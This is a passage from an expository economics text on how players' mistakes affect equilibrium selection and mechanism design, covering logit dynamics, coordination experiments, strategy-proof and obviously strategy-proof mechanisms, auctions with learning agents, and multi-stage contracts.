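Another way to answer Bergin and Lipman is to derive the error rates from the players' incentives. A mistake at all-A loses the player 2, because she gets 2 instead of 4, while a mistake at all-B loses her 3. If people less often make mistakes that lose them more, errors should be more common at all-A. The population also needs fewer errors to leave all-A, so both effects favour all-B. In symmetric two-action coordination games, the risk-dominant equilibrium is always the one where a lone deviation loses more. Blume showed in *How Noise Matters* that this equilibrium remains the long-run prediction when the odds of an error depend only on the payoff difference, in the same way for both actions.

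Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull let players reduce their error rates through effort in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (2002). For example, suppose that the effort of keeping her error rate down to e lowers a player's payoff by −δ ln e, where δ measures how hard it is to be careful. If a mistake lowers her payoff by L, she minimises eL − δ ln e by choosing e = δ/L. Her error rate is δ/2 at all-A and δ/3 at all-B. As δ falls, both rates fall in the same proportion, so the number of errors still decides the outcome.

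Bergin and Lipman agree that constant factors like 1/2 and 1/3 do not change the limit. But such factors can matter a great deal at a given error rate. A tenfold difference in error rates can offset the difference between 41 and 61 errors. If people in a population of 100 err 1 percent of the time at all-B and just over 0.1 percent of the time at all-A, the population spends about equal time at each. If they err even less often at all-A, the population spends more time there.

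The argument from losses also fails if people's error rates depend on how well they are doing rather than on what a mistake would lose them. Suppose the error rate is exp(−β × the best response's payoff). The exponents for leaving all-A and all-B are then 41 × 4 = 164 and 61 × 3 = 183, so the prediction is still all-B. If both players' payoffs against A rise by 1, so that A earns 5 against A and B earns 3, incentives and the 60 percent threshold stay the same. But the exponents become 205 and 183, so the prediction switches to all-A, whereas a rule based on losses would predict no change.

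### Logit play and simultaneous moves

If a game has a potential Φ and one randomly chosen player at a time updates by the logit rule, the long-run probability of each outcome is proportional to exp(βΦ), as in Ferraioli and Penna's two-player game. Play therefore concentrates on the outcomes with the highest potential as the precision β grows. When two people play the game above, the potential is 2 if both play A, 3 if both play B and 0 otherwise. At β = 3, they both play B about 95 percent of the time.

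This result can fail when players revise simultaneously. Suppose the two friends from the first section, who want to be in the same café, each get a payoff of 1 when they meet. If they revise one at a time with precision β = 5, they are together 99.3 percent of the time in the long run. If both revise in every round, each responds to where the other was in the previous round, and they are together only half the time in the long run, however high the precision.

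Simultaneous revision can even select the wrong equilibrium. Suppose three players always get the same payoff as one another, which depends on how many of them play B:

| Number playing B | Payoff to each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 |

Here the common payoff is also the potential. At β = 5, players who revise one at a time are all at A about 97 percent of the time. If all three revise in every round, they instead spend about 98 percent of their time at all-B. They can leave all-A through three simultaneous mistakes, which happen about once in 3.3 million rounds because each loses only 1 against the old profile. Leaving all-B takes just one mistake, but that mistake loses 4, so it happens about once in 160 million rounds.

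In *The Logit-Response Dynamics* (2010), Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Nick Netzer analysed the logit rule under arbitrary revision schedules and found that it can fail to select the potential maximiser when several players revise together, or when the game has only a weaker kind of potential. Jason Marden and Jeff Shamma later showed that players can revise independently and still reach the potential maximiser if each revises rarely enough. A designer can use this to restore the guarantee, but it slows everything down. In the three-player example at β = 5, each player would have to revise less than about once in 11,000 rounds.

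### What people do in the laboratory

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, ran an experiment on coordination in networks and found that 96 percent of decisions were best responses to the previous round. Players deviated less often when deviating would lose them more, as the logit rule assumes. Some players deviated more often than others, and deviations seemed related to trial and error. Mäs and Nax found little sign that deviations clustered in time or on the network.

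Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, reached a different conclusion. They ran 12 sessions at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, each with 20 students who played for 200 rounds. The students chose between two symbols, # and &, and earned the average of their payoffs against the other 19. One group preferred that everyone use #, and the other preferred &. In the first of three games, 11 students earned 0.57 for a match on # and 0.43 for a match on &, while the other nine earned 0.33 for # and 0.67 for &. Two students who chose different symbols earned nothing from each other. It was an equilibrium for everyone to use #, for everyone to use &, or for each group to use its own favourite.

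After each round, students learned how many people had chosen each symbol and what they themselves had earned. They departed from the best response to the previous round 7.6 percent of the time, and less often as the session went on. Someone who had just deviated did so again about half the time, compared with 3 to 4 percent for someone who had not. Some students said in exit surveys that they had deviated on purpose to show that they were unhappy with the current convention. (The software also repeated a student's previous choice if she ran out of time, which may have prolonged some deviations.)

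Lim and Neary conclude that the chance of a deviation depends on the payoff from the best response but not on the payoff from the deviation. The logit rule requires both payoffs to matter, and none of their sessions gave statistically clear support for both effects. They also find that people mostly deviate towards the symbol their own group prefers. The next table lists the deviation rates alongside the amount a lone deviator would lose if everyone else used the same symbol.

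| Who deviated | Game 1: loss, rate | Game 2: loss, rate | Game 3: loss, rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| & group, when # was best | 0.33, 20.9% | 0.29, 18.4% | 0.20, 34.8% |
| # group, when & was best | 0.43, 15.8% | 0.42, 78.6% | 0.42, 12.6% |
| # group, when # was best | 0.57, 2.3% | 0.58, 1.4% | 0.58, 6.5% |
| & group, when & was best | 0.67, 9.4% | 0.71, 4.8% | 0.80, 1.5% |

In the third game, deviations became steadily rarer as the loss rose, just as a rule based on losses predicts. The first two games mostly follow the same pattern, with some clear exceptions. Each group loses less by leaving the convention it dislikes, so this design has trouble separating deliberate pressure from ordinary sensitivity to losses. (The rates also include rounds in which play was away from a full convention and the loss was smaller.)

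The two payoffs in the regression are also hard to separate. When nearly everyone uses the same symbol, a deviation earns almost nothing, so the loss almost equals the best-response payoff. Within each group, as long as the same symbol is best, each additional # player raises one payoff and lowers the other by a fixed amount. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against loss-based errors than Lim and Neary's summary suggests. A later experiment by Sung-Ha Hwang, Lim, Neary and Jonathan Newton found deviations that were sensitive to payoffs and biased towards the deviator's preferred outcome.

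According to Lim and Neary, equal error rates make all-& stochastically stable in the first game and all-# in the other two. Logit errors give the same result in the first two games but make all-& stochastically stable in the third. If people deviate only towards their own group's favourite, all-& is stochastically stable in every game. The sessions mostly ended at all-& in the first game and all-# in the others. This matches the prediction from equal error rates, which is puzzling because individual choices contradict that assumption.

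This agreement may reflect starting points more than long-run behavior. In the second and third games, one or two deviations can take a population from the split to all-#, but reaching all-& takes at least four. Any session that passed through the split was therefore likely to end at all-#, whatever the long-run outcome would have been.

The assumption that people err independently also looks doubtful. In the first game, at least nine people must deviate at once to leave all-&. If people deviated independently at the rates in the table, this would happen about once in 2,500 rounds. Lim and Neary's sessions moved between the regions around different equilibria 5 to 27 times in 200 rounds, though many of these moves probably began at the split, which two or three deviations can upset. But if students deviate together to put pressure on the other group, a convention can collapse much sooner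 than it would if they deviated independently.

Two other experiments suggest that error rates from one setting may not apply in another. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced subjects coordinated on the higher-payoff equilibrium even though the other was risk dominant. Their reactions to deviations did not support the idea that noise favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, found that people coordinated more often when the experimenters drew the games' payoffs from a narrower range. They attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to cognitive noise, or imprecision in how people process payoffs. Error rates in the same game can therefore depend on which other games people expect to face.

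### Limiting which mistakes can occur

An engineer who programs the players can choose the pattern of mistakes instead of estimating it. Singh and Brown point out that logit play can select the best outcome in a potential game, but only by making every other outcome recur too, including terrible ones. To avoid this, their algorithms allow only mistakes that lower a player's payoff by no more than a set tolerance.

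The same restriction answers Bergin and Lipman's objection in the A and B game. With a tolerance of 2.5, a player may leave A when the other plays A, since this loses 2, but may not leave B when the other plays B, since this loses 3. Two such players eventually settle at B, however often they choose each permitted action. If one randomly chosen player moves at a time and picks each permitted action with equal probability, it takes five moves on average for both to go from A to B. They end up with 3 each instead of the 4 they would get at A, because the potential is higher at B. The designer still has to choose payoffs whose potential matches her own goal.

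Singh and Brown's games satisfy this condition, because each player's payoff is what she adds to a shared total. In one example, the best outcome is worth 1 and a poor equilibrium is worth 0.51. A player loses only 0.01 by leaving the poor equilibrium, but at least 0.2 by leaving the best outcome. With a tolerance of 0.1, players therefore leave the poor equilibrium and then stay at the best outcome. At higher tolerances, they start to leave the best outcome too, and the average falls.

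They also simulated two larger games in which each player had 50 actions, with 5,000 random starts for each tolerance. The total at the worst equilibrium was 0.765 of the best total in the first game and 0.783 in the second. In the second game, players at the worst equilibrium lost little by switching to their part of the best plan, and with tolerances up to about 0.1 they reached the best outcome and stayed there. In the first game, players lost much more by switching, and the average began to fall as soon as the tolerance was high enough for them to move between the good and bad outcomes. An engineer therefore needs to know something about the game to choose the tolerance.

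### Evidence that could settle the dispute

For human players, the most useful measurement would be how fast error rates at different conventions fall relative to each other as people become more careful. An experimenter could run the A and B game at several stakes and plot the log error rate at all-A against the log error rate at all-B. With 100 players who err independently and all revise at once, a slope above 1.49 would favour all-A as errors vanish, and a lower slope would favour all-B. The logit rule implies a slope of about 2/3, because a mistake loses 2 at all-A and 3 at all-B.

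The experimenter could also add the same amount to the payoffs of both options against A. If people respond only to the payoff they lose by making a mistake, their error rates should not change. If errors at all-A become much rarer, that would support Bergin and Lipman's concern about satisfied players.

These tests need to record which players err together, since a few coordinated deviations can matter more than the average error rate. They should also use small groups. With ten players who each err independently 7.6 percent of the time, the five simultaneous errors needed to leave all-A occur about once in 2,200 rounds, and the seven needed to leave all-B occur about once in 700,000. By running many groups in a laboratory, researchers could observe some leaving all-A, but they would still rarely see one leave all-B.

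## Is a dominant strategy enough protection?

Many of the earlier examples went wrong because players changed their behaviour to allow for someone else's errors. Alice left Top when Bob erred 3 percent of the time, and travelers raised their claims because they expected others to claim too much. A dominant strategy removes this problem. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof if reporting one's true preferences is a dominant strategy for everyone. Truth-telling is then a best response whatever the rate or pattern of the others' errors, and many economists treat such mechanisms as safe from mistakes. But players can still make mistakes of their own, and some of these reduce their payoffs so little that they may never notice.

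### A cheap mistake in a second-price auction

Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, values the object at 50. Her only rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If she bids 50, she wins half the time and pays 25 on average when she wins, so her expected surplus is 12.5. Bidding 60 changes her result only if the rival bids between 50 and 60. This happens 10 percent of the time, and she then pays on average 5 more than the object is worth to her. Overbidding by 10 therefore costs her 0.5 per auction, or 4 percent of her surplus. Underbidding by 10 costs her the same amount in missed profitable wins.

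She would be slow to learn from experience that this is a mistake. Her profit varies so much between auctions that she would have to try each bid about 8,600 times before the difference in average profit reached twice its standard error. She can learn faster by noticing when she pays more than 50, but that happens in only one auction in ten. Under the logit rule with β = 1, she would bid 60 about 61 percent as often as 50.

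If the rival bids his true value, her overbidding costs him 4.5 per auction on average, mostly because in 40 percent of auctions he bids above 60 and now pays 60 instead of 50. The seller gains the same 4.5. Dominance gives her a reason to stop overbidding, but by stopping she would save only a ninth of what her rival loses.

### Equilibria in which the wrong bidder wins

The auction also has Nash equilibria in which nobody bids truthfully. Suppose one bidder values the object at 50 and the other at 20. If the low-value bidder bids 60 and the high-value bidder bids 0, the low-value bidder gets the object for nothing. The high-value bidder could win only by paying 60, so neither gains by changing their bid.

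This equilibrium fails Selten's test because bidding 0 is weakly dominated. But the high-value bidder has little incentive to leave it. If the low-value bidder mistakenly makes a random bid between 0 and 100 in 1 percent of auctions, the high-value bidder gains only 0.125 per auction on average by bidding 50 instead of 0.

*Secure implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2007) proposes a stricter standard that excludes equilibria with the wrong outcome. A mechanism securely implements a choice rule if the players have dominant strategies that produce the right outcome and every Nash equilibrium produces it too.

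They prove that a rule meets this standard exactly when it is strategy-proof and has what they call the rectangular property. This property requires a set of false reports to produce the same outcome as the truth whenever each player would do equally well by switching alone to the truth. It is necessary because a report that does as well as a dominant strategy is a best response, so these false reports form a Nash equilibrium. With strategy-proofness, it is also sufficient, because each player in a Nash equilibrium does at least as well as by telling the truth, and dominance implies that she cannot do better, so the property applies.

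The auction fails this test. In the equilibrium above, the high-value bidder loses whether she bids 0 or her true value of 50, and the low-value bidder gets the object for nothing whether he bids 60 or his true value of 20. But if both bid their true values, the high-value bidder wins.

A dominant strategy is enough protection in the following mechanism for two flatmates who share a thermostat. Suppose each loses the square of the difference between the temperature and their ideal. The thermostat is set to the average of their reports, and each pays a charge equal to the square of the difference between the temperature and the other's report. If one flatmate's report is off by d, the sum of their loss and charge rises by d²/2, whatever the other reports. Truth-telling is therefore strictly dominant, so it is the only equilibrium.

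Few rules are securely implementable. Saijo and colleagues show that when people with single-peaked preferences vote without payments, any securely implementable rule either has a dictator or is inefficient. (Preferences are single-peaked if each person has an ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it on either side.) For a yes-or-no decision about a public project, no securely implementable rule maximises total surplus.

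*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom, 2003) compared two strategy-proof mechanisms in the laboratory, one with many Nash equilibria and one that was secure. People chose their dominant strategy more often in the secure mechanism. This supports the theory but does not show that the extra equilibria caused the difference. In a mechanism like the flatmates', every lie also leaves the liar worse off, which makes the dominant strategy easier to learn.

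### Which bad equilibria noisy play can approach

Secure implementation excludes a rule if it has any bad equilibrium, even one that real players would never approach. Velez and Brown (2019), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, use a weaker test, which they first called empirical strategy-proofness and revised in November 2026. They assume players choose one message more often than another exactly when its expected payoff is higher, as in many quantal response models. They consider only the equilibria that such play can approach.

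Suppose two people each own a house and prefer the other's. Each points to a house, and they swap if both point to the other's. As in the partners' vote, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to refuse by pointing to their own house, but noisy play cannot approach it. Pointing to the other's house is weakly dominant, so each player does it at least half the time. A player who points to their own house therefore misses a swap at least half the time.

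The same reasoning removes the equilibrium in which the low-value bidder wins the auction. The high-value bidder bids 50 at least some of the time. When that happens, a low-value bidder who bids 60 pays 50 for something worth 20 to him, so he would do better to bid 20.

Other bad equilibria of the auction survive. Suppose bids can be 1, 2 or 3, one bidder values the object at 3 and the other at 2, and both know this. The high-value bidder nearly always bids 3, so the other loses whether she bids 1 or 2. Bidding 2 is better for her only when the high-value bidder bids lower by mistake, so the low-value bidder may bid 1 almost as often as 2. As the errors vanish, play can approach an equilibrium in which she bids 1 half the time. The seller then gets 1.5 on average instead of 2.

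Velez and Brown prove that asking people for their preferences produces the right outcome in all the equilibria they consider, whatever the players know about one another, if and only if the rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy. A rule is non-bossy if no player can change the outcome without changing her own payoff. House swapping and choosing the median of people's ideal points both satisfy this condition, though neither is securely implementable in general. The auction is bossy because a losing bidder can change the price without changing her own payoff.

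A weaker condition is enough if every player considers every combination of the others' preferences possible. The condition is that any lie that changes the outcome without hurting the liar would hurt her under some other combination. The auction meets it.

What bidders know can therefore determine whether the auction works. Suppose three bidders value the object either at 10, 5 and 5 or at 6, 5 and 5. The two with a value of 5 can each bid 4 half the time without risk, because they know that the first bidder will bid at least 6. Both bid 4 a quarter of the time, and the price then falls to 4. If the first bidder's value might also be 1, bidding 4 is no longer safe. When that value is 1 and the other two both bid 4, they tie, though either would have won by bidding 5. If the bidders allow for this case, all the equilibria that Velez and Brown consider give the right outcome when the values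 are 10, 5 and 5.

The third case can be arbitrarily unlikely, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In the example with values of 3 and 2, suppose the low-value bidder thinks there is a 1 percent chance that her rival's value is 1. If her rival is truthful, bidding 1 instead of 2 costs her only 0.005. Velez and Brown acknowledge that the guarantee may apply only when play is very close to equilibrium, and they do not know how close.

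They compare their theory with auction data from an experiment by James Andreoni and colleagues, in which people played with the same values under two conditions:

| | Bidders knew only their own value | Bidders knew all values |
|---|---|---|
| Bids equal to the bidder's value | 68% | 51% |
| Prices equal to the second-highest value | 67% | 37% |
| Average revenue (truthful bids would give 56.5) | 56.3 | 60.7 |
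| Average price error in the last ten rounds | 1.0% | 15.1% |

Prices came much closer to the truthful ones when bidders knew less, as the theory suggests. But losing bidders who knew all the values mostly bid too much, which Andreoni and his co-authors attribute to spite. If so, these bids were deliberate attempts to make the winner pay more, not mistakes. The winner's value still averaged 95 percent of the highest value when bidders knew all the values, so the bids affected the price much more than they affected who won.

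### Making dominance obvious

People often miss a dominant strategy because they have to compare outcomes case by case to recognise it. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found in 1987 that people bid closer to the dominant strategy in an ascending clock auction than in a second-price sealed-bid auction. In a clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and choosing when to quit is strategically the same as choosing a sealed bid.

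Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, offers an explanation for why some dominant strategies are easier to recognize than others. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at the first point where a player could depart from it, the worst outcome from following it is at least as good as the best outcome from departing. Consider a bidder in an ascending clock auction who values the object at $10 when the clock shows $8. If she quits, she gets nothing, and if she stays until $10, she cannot lose money. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, a bid of $11 might win the object for $5 and a bid of $10 might lose. To recognize that bidding $10 is dominant, she has to see that whenever a bid of $11 wins for $5, a bid of $10 does too.

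Li tested this with 144 people in groups of four. He used the two standard auctions and an unfamiliar version of each, in which the highest bidder won only by beating the next bid by a hidden amount of up to $3, and then paid the next bid plus that amount. In a third pair of games, players chose among four cash prizes in order of priority, either by submitting a ranked list in advance or by picking a prize when their turn came. The clock auctions and picking in turn are obviously strategy-proof, while the sealed-bid auctions and ranked lists are strategy-proof but not obviously so.

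| | Rounds | Sealed bids or lists | Clock or turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction: average price error | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction: average price error | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prizes: games with a wrong outcome | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

These errors are large compared with the roughly $4 that a winning bidder in the standard auction would earn on average if everyone bid truthfully. When Li ran the prize game once with prizes twelve times as large, 40 percent of the games with lists still had a wrong outcome, compared with 8 percent when players took turns. Players who submitted a wrong list lost $2.30 on average.

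The results are also evidence against a simple logit model. Li's simulations suggest that standard quantal response equilibrium predicts larger errors in the clock auction than in the sealed-bid auction, but the observed errors were smaller. A designer who knows only how much each mistake lowers a player's payoff may therefore miss the effect of how she presents the choice.

It is less clear that obviousness explains the improvement. Other economists repeated Li's auctions and added three intermediate formats to separate the effects of seeing a rising clock, bidding on it live, and learning when others drop out. Only live bidding makes the strategy obviously dominant, and it had no significant effect. Almost all of the improvement came from differences in the feedback bidders received.

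Requiring obvious strategy-proofness also excludes useful rules. Top trading cycles extends the house swap to larger groups by finding circles of owners who each want the next one's house. Li proves that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can implement it for three or more people.

### Four ways to divide 20 units

Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, tested a case in which obviousness did not help. Pairs of people divided 20 units. Each person had an ideal amount and earned less the further their share was from it. The uniform rule gives both people 10 if their ideals are both at most 10 or both at least 10. Otherwise, the person whose ideal is closer to 10 gets their ideal amount and the other gets the rest. For example, if the ideals are 3 and 13, the shares are 7 and 13.

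Each of the experiment's 160 participants played 12 rounds under one of four mechanisms, knowing both players' ideals. In the direct mechanism, the two players reported their ideals at the same time. A sequential version let one player see the other's report before reporting. A version with live feedback showed each player the other's tentative report, but only the final reports counted.

In the obviously strategy-proof version, two people started with 10 units each. Both chose whether to move up by one unit, down by one or stop. If their choices were compatible, the shares kept moving in the same direction until someone opted out.

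| Mechanism | Followed the truthful strategy | Best responded | Reached the intended division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 35.3% | 71.3% | 48.7% |
| Sequential: first, second person | 34.6%, 36.8% | 60.5%, 85.5% | 53.9% |
| Direct with live feedback | 50.3% | 87.5% | 73.6% |
| Obviously strategy-proof | up to 45.7% | 62.0% | 43.8% |

In the obviously strategy-proof mechanism, people had to make several good decisions in a row. They moved towards their ideal in only 57 percent of first choices. Those moving towards it correctly continued 95 percent of the time, but only 61 percent stopped when they reached it. Even a 95 percent success rate at each step gives only a 70 percent chance of getting seven steps right.

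Many people in the direct mechanism reached the intended division without telling the truth. With ideals of 3 and 4, 55 percent of possible pairs of reports give the intended 10 units each. With ideals of 13 and 3, only about 3 percent give the intended division, so a false report is more likely to change the outcome.

Live feedback worked best because people could see what they would earn from each report. The uniform rule is also non-bossy, so if one person tells the truth and the other best responds, they reach the intended division. A designer can therefore protect this rule by helping people respond well, even if many never recognise the dominant strategy.

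### Mistakes in school and hospital admissions

Many cities assign school places by deferred acceptance. Each student applies to her first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects those it has no room for. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and this continues until no one is rejected. Listing schools in their true order of preference is a dominant strategy for students.

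A similar algorithm matches medical graduates with hospitals in the United States. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) reports that an applicant has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain by misreporting, and that the programme advises applicants to list jobs in their true order of preference. Yet 17 percent of applicants in a survey said they had not done so. In a paid experiment with the same algorithm, 23 percent of medical students who had recently used the real system submitted a false order.

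Researchers rarely know an applicant's true preferences, but some mistakes are hard to dispute. In several countries, students have ranked a degree programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) argues that confusion explains only some untruthful rankings, because students may have preferences that the standard model omits. For example, a student who dreads disappointment might not list a school that is likely to reject her.

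Leaving out schools that a student has almost no chance of entering usually has little effect on the assignment. Georgy Artemov, Yeon-Koo Che and Yinghua He study such omissions in *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025). In their large-market model, almost all students still get their favourite among the schools that would admit them, and the assignment approaches the one that truthful reports would produce.

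An analyst who treats the submitted lists as students' true preferences can still badly misjudge demand. Suppose all 1,000 students in a city prefer school A, but the 400 with the lowest scores leave it off their lists because they cannot get in. The analyst would conclude that only 60 percent prefer A. If the city then replaced scores with a lottery, she would underestimate the demand for A by 400 students. She could instead assume that each student was assigned to their favourite among the schools that would have admitted them. She would then infer nothing about how much the low-scoring students like A, because A would not have admitted them.

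Artemov and his co-authors support assuming truthful lists when simulating a new policy, provided the analyst has estimated the preferences correctly. Players' mistakes then have little effect on the predicted assignment.

### Bidding through software

Software that follows a learning rule without human lapses can still fail to bid truthfully. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who each tell a bidding agent what an item is worth to them and let the agent compete in a long series of auctions. The agents use low-regret learning rules such as multiplicative weights.

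When two such agents with values of 1 and 0.5 compete in second-price auctions, the high-value agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 and wins every time. The low-value agent then earns nothing no matter what it bids, so it has no reason to favour 0.5 over lower bids. It keeps spreading its bids between 0 and 0.5. As a result, the winner pays about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5, and neither agent has appreciable regret.

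The owners now have a reason to lie to their own agents. If one owner values the item at 0.4 and the other at 0.5, and both are truthful, the first owner always loses in the long run. If she tells her agent that her value is 1, she always wins in the long run, even though the other owner values the item more. She pays about 0.27, for a gain of about 0.13 per auction.

Occasional mistakes would help here. If the high-value agent bid at random between 0 and 1 in 1 percent of auctions, truthful bids would sometimes earn the low-value agent a profit. With a learning rate of 0.03, the low-value agent's probability of bidding 0 would fall by 95 percent relative to its probability of bidding 0.5 after about 80,000 auctions. The same reduction for a bid of 0.4 would take about 2 million auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan note that agents do learn to bid truthfully if they all start with a long enough period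 of random bidding.

In first-price auctions, by contrast, the winner pays her own bid, so a winning agent tries lower bids to save money, and the other agent starts winning whenever those bids fall too far. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that, for a broad class of learning rules that rarely use actions with poor past results, the high-value agent wins and pays about the second-highest value if play converges. Owners then have almost nothing to gain by lying in the long run, even though truthful bidding is not a dominant strategy in a single first-price auction. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends the convergence result to auctions with a minimum price and to agents with other goals.

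Second-price auctions are even more fragile if owners can pay one another. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that these auctions are then unstable when the two highest values differ, whatever regret-minimising rules the agents use. The owner with the highest value can offer the others a tiny payment for bidding zero. Their agents learn to accept because they would have lost anyway, so the seller gets almost nothing.

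## Do players trust one another's reasoning in multi-stage mechanisms?

A player with a dominant strategy need not predict what others will do. For many choice rules, however, no dominant-strategy mechanism exists. A designer can often implement such a rule by having players move in stages, so that a later player has a reason to punish an earlier player's lie. The earlier player must then trust the later one to see that reason and act on it. In experiments, people often lack this trust even when it is warranted.

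### A small doubt that sustains cooperation

Game theorists usually solve games with stages by backward induction, which starts from the last move and works back. Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section exactly 10,000 times. In the last round, defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever has happened before, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 9,999 can change that, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Each gets 1 a round instead of 3. Rare independent slips do not affect this argument, because a slip in one round does not help predict what the player will do in the next.

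A lasting doubt about the other player has a much larger effect, as Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Suppose Carl thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Ruth can only play tit-for-tat. In fact she is rational, and she knows what he thinks. Measured as gains over mutual defection, mutual cooperation is worth 2 a round to each player, while a lone defector gets 4 and the victim loses 1. If Ruth defects after Carl has cooperated, she reveals that she is rational. Backward induction then applies to the rest of the game, so she gets at most 4 now and nothing afterwards.

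If Ruth imitates tit-for-tat, Carl still thinks there is at least a 1 percent chance that she is a tit-for-tat player. With n rounds to go, he could cooperate until she first defects and defect from then on. He would earn 2n against a real tit-for-tat player and lose at most 1 otherwise, so his equilibrium strategy must earn him at least 0.02n − 1 on average. A tit-for-tat player never falls more than 5 behind her opponent, so Ruth also does well by imitating one if many rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues combine bounds of this kind to prove that she imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than 602 rounds remain.

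Carl then has good reason to cooperate as well. Neither player defects while more than 603 rounds remain, provided they play an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on without hurting one of them. Ruth and Carl therefore cooperate in at least the first 9,397 of the 10,000 rounds. The 603 figure is the same for a game of any length, but it rises to about 6,000 if Carl's doubt is only 0.1 percent. The theorem does not guarantee any cooperation in a 100-round game at either level of doubt, although Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose.

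Carl and Ruth can cooperate even if Carl has no such doubt. Suppose he knows that Ruth is rational, but she is not sure that he knows. She then imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling him, and he pretends to be fooled because he benefits too. The same can happen if Carl is unsure whether Ruth knows that he knows, and so on. Cooperation breaks down completely only if her rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

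The result depends on what the players suspect. If Carl thinks Ruth might enjoy mutual cooperation, and she has no doubts about his payoffs, constant defection remains the only equilibrium. If each suspects this of the other, they can cooperate until near the end, but there are also equilibria without lasting cooperation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible.

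### A contract that relies on backward induction

Designers of multi-stage mechanisms need backward induction to succeed, unlike players in the prisoner's dilemma, who benefit when it fails. Moore and Repullo's *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (1988) showed that mechanisms with at most three stages can implement almost any choice rule in most settings with at least one private good. The rule does not have to satisfy Maskin's monotonicity, and two players are often enough.

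Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) tested a contract of this kind in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*. A buyer and a seller agree to trade a good that will turn out to be worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. Both will learn its value, but a court cannot verify it. They want the price to be half the value, so they agree on these rules:

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If the seller does not challenge this, he pays 35 or 10.
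2. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and receives a new offer. The price is 75 if he announced "high" and 25 if he announced "low".
3. If the buyer accepts the new offer, the seller gets the new price and the fine. If he rejects it, they do not trade and the seller also pays a fine of 25.

The table gives the results for a good worth 70 when the buyer responds to a challenge in the way that earns him most.

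| Buyer announces | Seller | Buyer's response | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (true) | does not challenge | – | 35 | 35 |
| High (true) | challenges | rejects 75 | −25 | −25 |
| Low (false) | does not challenge | – | 60 | 10 |
| Low (false) | challenges | accepts 25 | 20 | 50 |

A seller who expects these responses challenges a lie but not the truth, so the buyer gets 35 by telling the truth and 20 by lying. If the good is worth 20, the buyer would reject an offer at 25, so the seller has no reason to challenge a truthful report of "low" either.

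Suppose the buyer of a high-value good thinks the seller will challenge the truth with probability a and a lie with probability b. He expects 35 − 60a from telling the truth and 60 − 40b from lying. If he is sure she will challenge a lie, he should tell the truth only if a is below 25 percent. If he is sure she will not challenge the truth, he should tell the truth only if b is above 62.5 percent.

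The contract tolerates a fair number of mistakes by the seller if the buyer correctly judges how likely they are. If the seller challenges a truthful buyer with probability p and fails to challenge a lying one with the same probability, the buyer earns more by telling the truth as long as p is below 15 percent. The seller also has to trust the buyer, because challenging a lie pays only if the buyer accepts the new offer more than 47 percent of the time.

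### Fear of a wrongful challenge

Aghion and colleagues recruited 348 students at the University of Melbourne for their main sessions. Each student remained a buyer or a seller throughout and met a new partner in every round. In half of the rounds, both partners knew the value of the good.

In these rounds, sellers behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. They challenged less than 5 percent of true announcements and 93.4 percent of lies. Buyers accepted the new offer after more than 90 percent of challenged lies and always rejected it after a challenged true announcement. Yet buyers with a high-value good lied 30.8 percent of the time, and about a quarter still lied in the last four rounds. Given how often sellers challenged, these buyers would have earned about 32.5 on average by telling the truth and 22.6 by lying.

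To find out why, the researchers ran longer sessions with 90 other people and paid them for accurate statements of what they expected. On average, buyers expected sellers to challenge the truth 30.4 percent of the time and a lie 58.7 percent of the time, but the real rates were 9.1 and 85.0 percent. Given these average beliefs, a buyer would expect to earn 16.8 from telling the truth and 36.5 from lying, whereas at the real rates the truth earns 29.5 and a lie 26.0. Lying would still appear to earn more if only one of the two beliefs were corrected.

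These averages may exaggerate the buyers' pessimism, because the real rates are close to 0 and 100 percent and careless answers would also push the averages towards the middle. But in the main sessions, where buyers chose only between words such as "unlikely" and "likely", those who thought a truthful report was likely to be challenged were about 40 percentage points more likely to lie than those who thought it would never be challenged.

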